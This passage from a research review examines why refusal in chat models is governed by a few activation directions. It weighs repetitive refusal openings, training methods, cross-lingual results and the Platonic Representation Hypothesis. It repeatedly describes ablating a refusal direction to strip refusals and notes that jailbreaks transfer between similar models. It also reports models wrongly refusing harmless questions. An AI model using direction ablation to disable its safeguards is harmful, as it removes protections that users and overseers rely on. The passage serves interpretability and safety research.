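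The size of the effect is uncertain. Over the course of training, ablation reduced the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16, a difference of seven of the 40 questions. The model could also already refuse before this training, so the runs show how repeated openings affect the extension of refusal to a new topic, not how a refusal mechanism first forms in a base model. Still, the questions were harmless, so the effect of repetition does not depend on the model detecting harm.

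The derivation covers only the first token of the reply and only supervised training, while most chat models also go through preference training or reinforcement learning. All the measurements come from one small model and English prompts.

Abu Shairah and colleagues extended the evidence to larger models by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and two smaller Qwen 2.5 chat models on 4,289 harmful requests with long refusals. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, then declined, then gave an ethical reason. When they ablated the most effective direction, the original chat models refused 14% to 21% of harmful questions, while the fine-tuned ones refused 91% to 97%. This fits Labunets's account, since a reply that begins by describing its topic opens differently for each request. However, they did not train comparison models on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the difference could come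 from the additional safety training or the longer replies.

### Refusal as an outlier target

Zhang and colleagues call a kind of reply an outlier mode if the base model would assign it a much lower probability than its replies to ordinary requests and if it hardly changes with the prompt. They argue that stock refusals meet both conditions, so a model learns them as an exception to its normal use of language.

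Their main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful ones. In separate runs, the harmful instructions were paired with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or safe replies written for each request. The model learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. Within about 100 training steps, it produced either one almost word for word, including for harmful requests it had not trained on. The individually written replies never scored as high, but the score measured word overlap with a target text, which favours targets that are always the same.

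The result for the unrelated sentence matters most because it shows that the model could attach any constant output to harmful requests, whether or not it meant "no". With a constant output, the decision token only has to represent whether a request should trigger that output, and one direction can represent a yes-or-no distinction. Replies that discuss the particular request need more information about it. This is a simpler argument than Labunets's for why a few directions are enough to control refusal, although it doesn't show that training will find a solution that uses so few.

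Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients that each target produces in the output layer's weights, using the same four harmful prompts for every target.

| Target reply | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine with fixed-refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
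| Safe reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal was nearly as unlikely as the unrelated sentence, and both required large changes to the model. Their gradients also partly agreed. Some of this agreement is expected because both targets teach the model to stop predicting what it would otherwise have said, which is the second term in Labunets's gradient. Zhang and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot separate the effects of a reply's length, its connection to the request, and its likelihood under the original model. They also accept that base models sometimes refuse, but their claim is only about how unlikely a particular stock reply is for a given request.

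The evidence that outlier refusals are easier to forget is mixed, and weaker than the evidence about how models learn repeated refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on either fixed refusals or request-specific safe replies, then on 10,000 ordinary instructions, and measured the rate of harmful answers before and after this last stage. Models trained on request-specific replies were safer at both points. But Llama 3 was the only model in which the rate rose clearly more after fixed refusals (38 percentage points, against 26 after request-specific replies). The increases were similar in Mistral (63 and 60), and in Qwen 2.5 the increase was slightly smaller after fixed refusals (26 and 30).

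#### What repetition does to the input

Repeated openings also affect which features of a request lead to refusal. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on safety examples with and without a stock refusal sentence, then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of these questions in XSTest when the safety examples contained only an explanation of the harm, but 39% when each example also began with the stock refusal. The refusal's meaning was not the main cause, since the model still answered only 44% when "Thank you for asking!" replaced it. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal instead of one raised the rate from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% without a refusal sentence.

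In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to safety examples whose requests contained a particular word. When they added it to the examples containing "shoot", about 51 of the 256, the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose a different word, the model still answered 88% to 90% of the harmless "shoot" questions. Starting refusals with the same sentence apparently encourages the model to associate refusal with whatever surface feature accompanies that sentence in training. Two developers using stock refusals could therefore get equally simple mechanisms that respond to different words.

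### Changing the training method

If the training target shapes the mechanism, changing the target should change the mechanism, even in the same base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse in three ways:

- Imitation: the model learns to reproduce suitable replies.
- Preference training: the model learns to favour a better reply over a worse one, using a method called ORPO.
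- Written reasoning: the model learns to reproduce replies in which an explanation of whether the request is safe precedes the answer.

They then extracted a refusal direction from each of the nine resulting models. The three versions of each model started from the same weights, so their directions can be compared without a rotation.

In all three base models, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from written reasoning. All three methods still moved the direction away from the base model's and from one another's. In Gemma, the cosine between the imitation and preference directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers. All three of Gemma's directions became more alike across some middle layers. In Qwen, only the imitation and preference directions did so, and this convergence was weakest in Llama.

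The lengths of the directions followed a related pattern. In Llama and Qwen, after imitation or preference training, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations, peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 and then shrank. After training with written reasoning, the gap grew gradually without a sharp peak. Gemma's preference-trained version was an exception because its gap kept growing into the late layers.

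#### How fair the comparison is

Preference training used different data from the other methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched. Imitation and written reasoning used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless and 4,000 came from BeaverTails. Preference training also needs a rejected reply for each prompt, so they returned to the original BeaverTails dataset and ended up with 11,179 prompts. Differences between preference training and the other methods could come from the data.

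Imitation and preference training may give similar directions partly because ORPO, the preference method, includes an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred reply. Other kinds of preference training, or reinforcement learning, might give directions that differ more.

The comparison between imitation and written reasoning is the cleaner one, and also the one that shows the consistent difference. But the written reasoning changed several things at once, since GPT-4o wrote the explanations and they made the replies longer and more specific to the request.

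Labunets's derivation suggests one reason for the difference. After training with written reasoning, Gemma begins its replies to both harmful and harmless requests with a marker that opens its reasoning. This shared first token pulls the averages for both groups the same way, so it does little to separate them. The separation has to come from later tokens, which vary much more. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Llama version sometimes refused plainly harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its refusal direction still differed from those of the other two methods.

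#### Models that already reason

Reasoning models from other developers show a similar change. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four, three of which had learned to reason from a larger teacher model's text. Ablating a single refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also damaged other abilities, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Arditi and colleagues had found almost no such damage in chat models that reply immediately.

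Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning affects the decision to refuse. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five passages of reasoning and then five answers from each passage. Answers that followed the same passage agreed much more often than answers that followed different ones, so the reasoning did influence the decision. Ri and colleagues found that the activation at the first reasoning token predicts the outcome fairly well. Both findings can hold if the outcome is settled early for most prompts and depends on the reasoning for the rest.

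For some of the undecided prompts, a few opening words still mattered a great deal. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, compliance with one request averaged 0.98 after one first sentence and 0.00 after another with almost the same meaning, over 15 attempts each, where 1 is full compliance. A Qwen model with the same teacher averaged 1.00 and 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so the prompts are not typical. But the results suggest that teaching a model to reason can move the decisive opening from the reply to the reasoning without removing it. In GPT-OSS 20B, whose developer trained it explicitly to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

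### A common form without common content

Labunets's derivation requires refusals to share an opening that ordinary replies mostly lack. It doesn't depend on what the requests are about, who wrote the refusals, or which feature of a request triggers refusal. Developers who train on entirely different examples can therefore produce models in which a few directions control refusal, even if refusal in those models differs in almost every other way.

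Repetition could also produce some similarity in geometry. At the last layer, the common push points towards the output vector of the refusal's first token. If two models arrange their output vectors similarly and both learn refusals that start with "I", a rotation that matches the vocabularies would also bring the pushes closer together. We have less reason to expect a match if one model's refusals start with "I" and the other's with "Sorry". The effect should also be weaker in the middle layers, where Labunets found only partial agreement with the refusal direction.

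A repetitive target doesn't determine which prompts a model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues used the same data and the same imitation training for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but Llama wrongly refused 60% of XSTest's harmless questions, Gemma 36% and Qwen 62%. The parts of the network that mattered most also differed. One attention head had the largest effect in Llama, while in Qwen the largest effects came from MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token's activation separately. In Gemma, many components had effects of similar size.

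The eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared fit this pattern within a single model. Each kind has a different direction, but adding any of these directions has much the same effect, perhaps because different reasons for refusing lead to the same few opening words.

The main problem with this explanation is that models also have simple directions for properties with no repeated reply, such as the truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues found in a base model. A model therefore doesn't need repetition to represent a distinction along one direction. Repetition may instead determine how completely refusal depends on that direction.

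A stricter experiment would train one base model several times on the same harmful requests, changing only the number of different openings in the refusals, and extract the refusal directions from each version. Kim and Kim trained base models on refusals with varied openings but did not compare refusal directions, while Labunets measured directions in a model that had already learned to refuse. If a single direction controlled refusal as completely after training with sixteen equally common openings as with one, repetition would not explain why refusal takes this form across models.

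## The view that capable models converge on the same representations

Simple directions that form without a repeated reply, such as the one for truthfulness, may come from learning itself. If there is a best way to represent the world that people write about, any sufficiently capable network should come close to it, regardless of who built it or what text it learned from. Two such networks would then resemble each other the way two accurate, independently drawn maps of a city do.

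### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Their claim covers models trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as text and images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In the analogy, text and images are the shadows, and models gradually recover the world that casts them.

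"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three arguments for this convergence. The first is that few solutions work for many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can do so in many ways, but each further task rules some of them out. Predicting text involves a great many tasks, since the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or a character's motives. The second is that two large networks can both reach the best solution, while two small ones may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations. The third is that training tends to favour simple fits, which leads large networks to the same one even though they could fit their data in many needlessly complicated ways.

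These arguments describe pressures and don't prove convergence. Huh and colleagues did prove it for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one observation of each kind. The learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs, using the dot product of their activations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. The best solution is

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

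where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose poisonings and arrests each turn up in 10% of passages. By chance they would occur together in 1% of passages. If they do so in 4%, the dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. A learner that sees photographs of the same events finds the same 4% and arrives at the same value. The constant cancels in the distances between activations, so the two learners agree on all distances, and their activations differ only by a rotation and a shift.

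Chat models don't meet these conditions. They learn by predicting the next token, and an event can have many descriptions or none. Huh and colleagues also point out that a belief in free speech is easy to write down but hard to photograph. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence up to a rotation for another kind of network, which learns by matching two views of the same scene. The paper found that next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples from the same text to reach the same result. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed for the models that refuse requests.

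### Comparing neighbours and kernels

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ is the set of $k$ items whose activations in model A lie nearest to that of item $i$.

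Suppose $k$ = 3 and the request is about stealing a car. In model A, the three nearest requests are about picking pockets, burgling a house and forging a passport. In model B, they are about picking pockets, burgling a house and repairing a car. The models share two of the three neighbours, so the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average overlap across all requests. It depends only on distances, so no alignment step is needed.

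Two unrelated models would have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues found that overlap rose to as much as 0.16 as language models became better at predicting text. That is about sixteen times chance but far below 1, and they left open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement.

Language models resemble each other much more closely than they resemble vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of at most 0.14 between vision and language models on the Wikipedia captions, but about 0.5 between two language models. Much of the difference probably comes from features that texts share with each other but not with pictures. Models that learn from the same data can also agree because they have picked up its quirks, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct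 AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains. The weaker agreement between text and image models is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the agreement between language models.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the trend with capability holds for newer language models. The correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its overlap with a vision model was 0.66 on detailed captions and 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Scores on science questions were also related to overlap, but scores on grade-school mathematics were not significantly related. Overlap with vision seems to reflect knowledge of the world more than general ability, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

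A kernel comparison uses every pair of items instead of just the nearest ones. A model's kernel is the table of dot products between its activations for all pairs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first centres the activations on their mean, then takes the cosine between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert_F \,\lVert K_B \rVert_F}$$

Two models can have the same nearest neighbours even if the overall shapes of their spaces differ. Suppose three items lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in model A, and at 0, 1 and 30 in model B. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for $k$ = 1 is perfect, but CKA is 0.91 because the relative distances differ.

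### Harm as a regularity, refusal as a policy

The hypothesis predicts convergence much more strongly for recognising harm than for refusing. Harm is a regularity in human text, and a model has to represent it to predict that text well, which is also part of the shared-text explanation. All three of Huh and colleagues' arguments apply to recognising harm, and base models represent harm before any safety training.

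Developers choose which requests a model should refuse. No fact about the world determines whether an assistant should explain how to pick a lock, and two careful developers can decide differently. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that must do many things well, and they accept that a system built for a special purpose may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Refusal training resembles a special purpose because it trains one yes-or-no decision, and a model can get most of its training examples right by responding to alarming words. The idealised proof also covers only learners whose data have the same co-occurrence statistics, and developers who choose different requests to refuse create different statistics.

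The argument from simplicity could still apply to the form of refusal. Once a model represents harm and has learned a stock reply, connecting the two through a few directions may be the simplest solution. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers' shared preferences can make AI systems similar. Companies that face similar laws and customers will tend to write similar policies, which would make their models refuse similar requests, but this common cause would be outside the network.

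Neighbour overlap is also a poor way to study refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations vary very little along the refusal direction. Suppose two requests differ by 10 units in topic and by 0.5 along the refusal direction. Their squared distance is 100.25, and the refusal direction contributes only 0.25 of it. Two models could therefore share most of their neighbours and still refuse quite different requests. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement between vision and language models, and that discarding the directions with the least variance left the agreement intact or slightly improved it. The discarded directions could easily include a refusal direction.

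### Does the similarity survive correction?

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. Kernel measures give positive scores even to unrelated activations, and these scores grow with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

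The chance level of CKA has a simple formula. If the two sets of activations have participation ratios $\mathrm{PR}_A$ and $\mathrm{PR}_B$ (the effective number of directions they use), pairing $n$ items at random gives an average CKA of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 items, two models would score about 0.10 by chance if their participation ratios were 100, and 0.39 if the ratios were 400. The chance level of neighbour overlap is 0.01 in both cases.

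Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items in one model, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recomputing the score many times, including the search for the best layers. They took roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

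A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the misfit that remains after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or global shape. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

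If the weaker claim is correct, convergence could explain why models group harmful requests in similar ways. It would explain matching refusal directions less well, because shared neighbours don't guarantee that directions match after a rotation.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why two models can place the same items close together even when the exact distances differ. They treat each activation as a sum of vectors, one for each attribute of the item. Two models may represent the same attributes but give them different weights. Items that share many attributes then stay close together in both models, but the exact distances change. They also found that representations from language models and text-embedding models align more closely for frequent words than for rare ones, as one would expect if scarce data makes representations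 noisy. By the same reasoning, representations of theft should align more closely across models than those of an obscure chemical hazard, though the word experiment did not test this.

#### The reply to the calibration result

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that calibration can itself remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that matched best. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.56 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.267, so the larger model looks less similar even though its raw score was higher.

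They tested this in four families of language models, using the average rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their results also show that these trends are fragile. The study included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Normalising the activations differently changed the trend in BLOOMZ's middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

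Another argument for global convergence has held up less well. You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models agree globally on which items are related and disagree only on exact distances. Their global measure compares spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local measure.

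The number of items also affects the measured overlap. When Shi and colleagues increased the set of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept ten neighbours per item, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from a little over twice the chance level to about fourteen times. Both sides of the dispute accept that models agree more than expected by chance, but they disagree about whether the agreement extends beyond neighbours and whether it grows with capability.

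#### Untrained models and late layers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) raises a more basic problem, because it found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones. It compared 14 chat models, and versions of the same networks with random weights, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively.

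Inflated chance scores can't explain the second pair of figures, because the chance level for five neighbours among 800 questions is below 0.01. More likely, even an untrained network passes on much of its input. Questions from the same test have similar wording and format, so their activations may be close together in any network that mixes tokens in the same general way. If so, a high score between two trained models is poor evidence of convergence unless it exceeds the score between their untrained versions.

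Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, a pattern they call convergent perception and divergent cognition. If the same pattern held for refusal, models would represent a harmful request in similar ways and then process it differently.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the same study's separate breakdown by depth, in which trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones, both higher than the untrained average. The result evidently depends on how the layers are grouped. The dividing point also concerns correct answers, not refusals, so the gap between 0.875 and 0.274 is only an analogy for a harm signal followed by a decision.

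There is also evidence that models agree near the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* measured how activations affect what a model produces, and found that a rotation fitted on some words also worked for others. A direction for a word, carried from a text-only model into a model that takes images, changed which object the second model reported seeing. Convergence can therefore extend to how models use a representation. However, unlike the definition of a dog, the definition of a request to refuse differs between models.

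#### Reality or just similar text?

Even if models do share representations, they may not be converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar reading. Topically related concepts clustered reliably in three of the four models tested, but synonyms that looked nothing alike clustered reliably in only one. This suggests that the models had learned which words occur together more than what the words mean.

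The more modest claim would be enough to explain a common harm representation. It also brings the hypothesis close to the shared-text explanation, and the two differ mainly in what should happen when models learn from separate text. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, tested this with two artificial languages that had the same abstract structure but no words in common. Networks trained on only one of the languages still represented a sentence and its translation similarly, mainly in their middle layers. The representations were less alike near the input and output, where processing depends on the particular language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that models trained on separate natural languages also match well after a rotation. Similar content can evidently produce similar representations without shared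 documents.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Comparing languages can also test whether refusal depends on meaning or on particular words. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and first measured how often three chat models answered the harmful ones.

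| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

They then extracted refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai requests. Ablating any one of these directions removed most refusals in every language where the models normally refused. Adding a direction increased refusals, and in Gemma it reduced the share of harmful requests answered to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

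The English refusal direction controls refusals in Chinese and Thai, even though these begin with words other than "I". This counts against the idea that the direction responds only to English vocabulary, and against the simplest version of the account based on repeated openings, in which the direction only promotes the word "I".

The neighbour-based form of the hypothesis does not require shared directions. Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity, where two languages have the same neighbours, from alignment, where they use the same directions. Only alignment lets a direction from one language work in another. In their experiments with artificial languages, alignment appeared when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Chat models' training text contains many such mixtures, so a single refusal direction for many languages may result as much from the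 data as from any general tendency to converge.

The result also concerns the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm. A model could detect harm separately in each language and pass every signal to one refusal stage, and a direction from any one language would then control refusal in all of them. Wang and colleagues describe the refusal direction as downstream of recognising harm, and they found recognition less uniform across languages. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, harmful and harmless requests in Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. However, this score doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, but Llama answered most harmful requests in Yoruba.

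#### Languages with little training data

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B. The unmodified model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | English requests answered after ablating this language's direction |
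|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 33% |

The results for Belarusian were much like those for the languages in the earlier study. In Bashkir and Tajik, where the model rarely refuses, the English direction still had a clear effect. But the directions extracted from those two languages had little effect, even on requests in the same language. Ablating the Bashkir direction reduced the share of harmful Bashkir requests that the model answered from 88% to 72%.

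The angles between directions did not predict these effects well. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one, yet ablating the English direction removed more than half of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and in Tajik. One plausible reason is that a language with hardly any refusals gives a poor estimate of the refusal direction, because the difference between its averages mostly reflects something else. The model may still use the shared refusal stage when it does refuse in Bashkir.

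Ivanova also found that harmful and harmless requests were much less distinct in these languages, with separation scores of 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, against 0.36 in English. This is consistent with the idea that refusal depends on meaning, to the extent that the model can extract meaning from the language. But the data can't rule out that the developers simply included too few safety examples in those languages. Measuring how well the base model separates the same requests would help distinguish between these explanations.

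### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The hypothesis predicts that capable models will group harmful requests in similar ways even if they were trained on different text. The agreement should be clearest in the middle layers and at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. It should grow with capability and exceed the agreement between untrained networks. Whether the harm directions should also match after a rotation depends on the unresolved dispute about global similarity.

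The hypothesis predicts much less about the decision to refuse. It gives a reason to expect that a simple mechanism controls refusal once a model represents harm, and it is consistent with two models refusing the same flagrantly harmful requests because both represent them as harmful. But it gives no reason to expect models to agree on doubtful cases, or to make the decision at the same depth in the network.

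Similar representations can still affect behaviour. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026) found that, among 20 open models, those with more similar representations share more safety failures. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if two highly capable models trained on separate text grouped harmful requests no more similarly than their untrained versions did. Matching refusal decisions on borderline requests would not be evidence for the hypothesis, because similar company policies could produce them just as well.

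## Which explanations predict similarity and which predict difference

Several of these explanations predict the same similarities, so finding a similarity does not show which explanation is right. Biologists have the same problem when two species share a trait. Humans, bats and porpoises have the same arrangement of forelimb bones because they inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology. Whales and fish have similar streamlined bodies because that shape suits swimming. Whales descend from land mammals and evolved the shape separately from fish, which is called convergence.

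Two models can inherit the same trait from shared pretraining text, safety datasets or teacher models, which act like common ancestors. The Platonic hypothesis instead attributes similarity to convergence. Chat templates and stock refusals could be inherited or convergent, since developers can copy them or arrive at them independently. A single trait can also be partly inherited and partly convergent. Birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately. Similarly, two models could inherit a harm representation from similar web text and separately develop the step that links it to refusal.

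### Which similarities point to a common cause

Darwin wrote that adaptive similarities, such as the shape of whales and fish, are "almost valueless" as evidence of ancestry. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, tested this claim using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation $O$ favours hypothesis $H_1$ over $H_2$ if it is more probable under $H_1$, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio $P(O \mid H_1)/P(O \mid H_2)$. In their simplest model, a trait that two species share favours common over separate ancestry by

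$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a species has the trait, $r$ is the rate at which the trait changes, and $t$ is the time since the common ancestor. If the ancestor is very recent, the ratio is about $1/p$. A trait that 90% of species have gives a ratio of at most 1.11, while a trait that 1% have can give a ratio of 100.

Nobody knows these probabilities for language models, but the same reasoning applies. Researchers have found a simple way to control refusal in nearly every chat model they have examined, so finding one in two more models is weak evidence that those two share a source. Both models refusing the same harmless question, such as one about filing cabinets, would be much stronger evidence.

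Useful traits can also be good evidence of ancestry. The genetic code is useful, yet its near universality strongly supports common ancestry. Sober and Steel suggest that this is because selection kept the code from changing, which corresponds to a low $r$ in the formula. Chat templates may be similar. The exact marker tokens are arbitrary, but changing them would break software that depends on them. Two models with identical markers therefore probably have a common source, but the mere fact that both mark a boundary between request and reply is no evidence of one.

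#### An illustrative likelihood ratio

Suppose two web-trained models have matching harm directions, and that shared text and general convergence each give this result a probability of 0.9 (a number invented for illustration). The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the match favours neither explanation.

Now suppose the two models have no text in common. The probability of a match might still be 0.9 under general convergence, but only 0.2 under shared text. A match would then be 4.5 times as likely under convergence, and a mismatch would be 8 times as likely under shared text (0.8 against 0.1). Experiments are therefore most useful when the explanations predict different results.

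### Why chat models are not independent samples

Testing more models adds little evidence if the models are closely related. Suppose each model found to have a simple refusal direction multiplies the odds of some explanation by 1.2. Thirteen independent models would multiply the odds by $1.2^{13}$, or about 10.7. But the thirteen models in Arditi and colleagues' study come from five families, and models in one family usually share much of their training data. If each family counts as one case, the factor is only $1.2^5$, or about 2.5.

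The families may not be independent either. If the errors of $N$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the models are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Copies of one model are an extreme case, but models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

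That figure is probably too low, because the outcome of a question affects every model's error. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared any information. More generally, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, models tend to fail together on hard questions, and estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the baseline allows for such effects.

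*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more correlated errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Convergence among capable models could explain this last result, but so could shared data, since the most accurate models may have learned from more of the same text. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. Neither study measured refusal, so they can't show how many independent cases the thirteen models represent, but five is a better estimate than thirteen and may still be too high.

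### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause of similarity. Each of the first five columns changes only one thing between two models. The last column removes all shared text, including safety data, and any shared teacher. The cells list the levels at which the models should still be alike. "Harm geometry" means that the models' harm directions match after a rotation, though their refusal directions may not. "Behaviour" refers to borderline requests, since models may refuse obviously harmful ones under almost any explanation.

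| Explanation | New pretraining run, same data | New corpus | New safety data | New architecture | New template or reply style | No shared text or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | input, harm geometry | input, for harms in both corpora | input, harm geometry | input, harm geometry | input, harm geometry | none |
| Reused safety datasets | input, behaviour | input, behaviour | none | input, behaviour | input, behaviour | none |
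| Shared teacher | behaviour | behaviour | behaviour, if the teacher is the same | behaviour | behaviour | none |
| Similar chat templates | form | form | form | form | none after a new template | form |
| Short, repetitive refusals | form | form | form | form | form, unless replies become varied | form |
| General convergence | form, input, harm geometry | form, input, harm geometry | form, input, harm geometry | form, input, harm geometry | form, input, harm geometry | form, input, harm geometry |
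| Measurement | apparent form, input and geometry | the same | the same | the same | the same | the same |

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* made the first three changes in small models, and other studies have compared architectures and reply styles.

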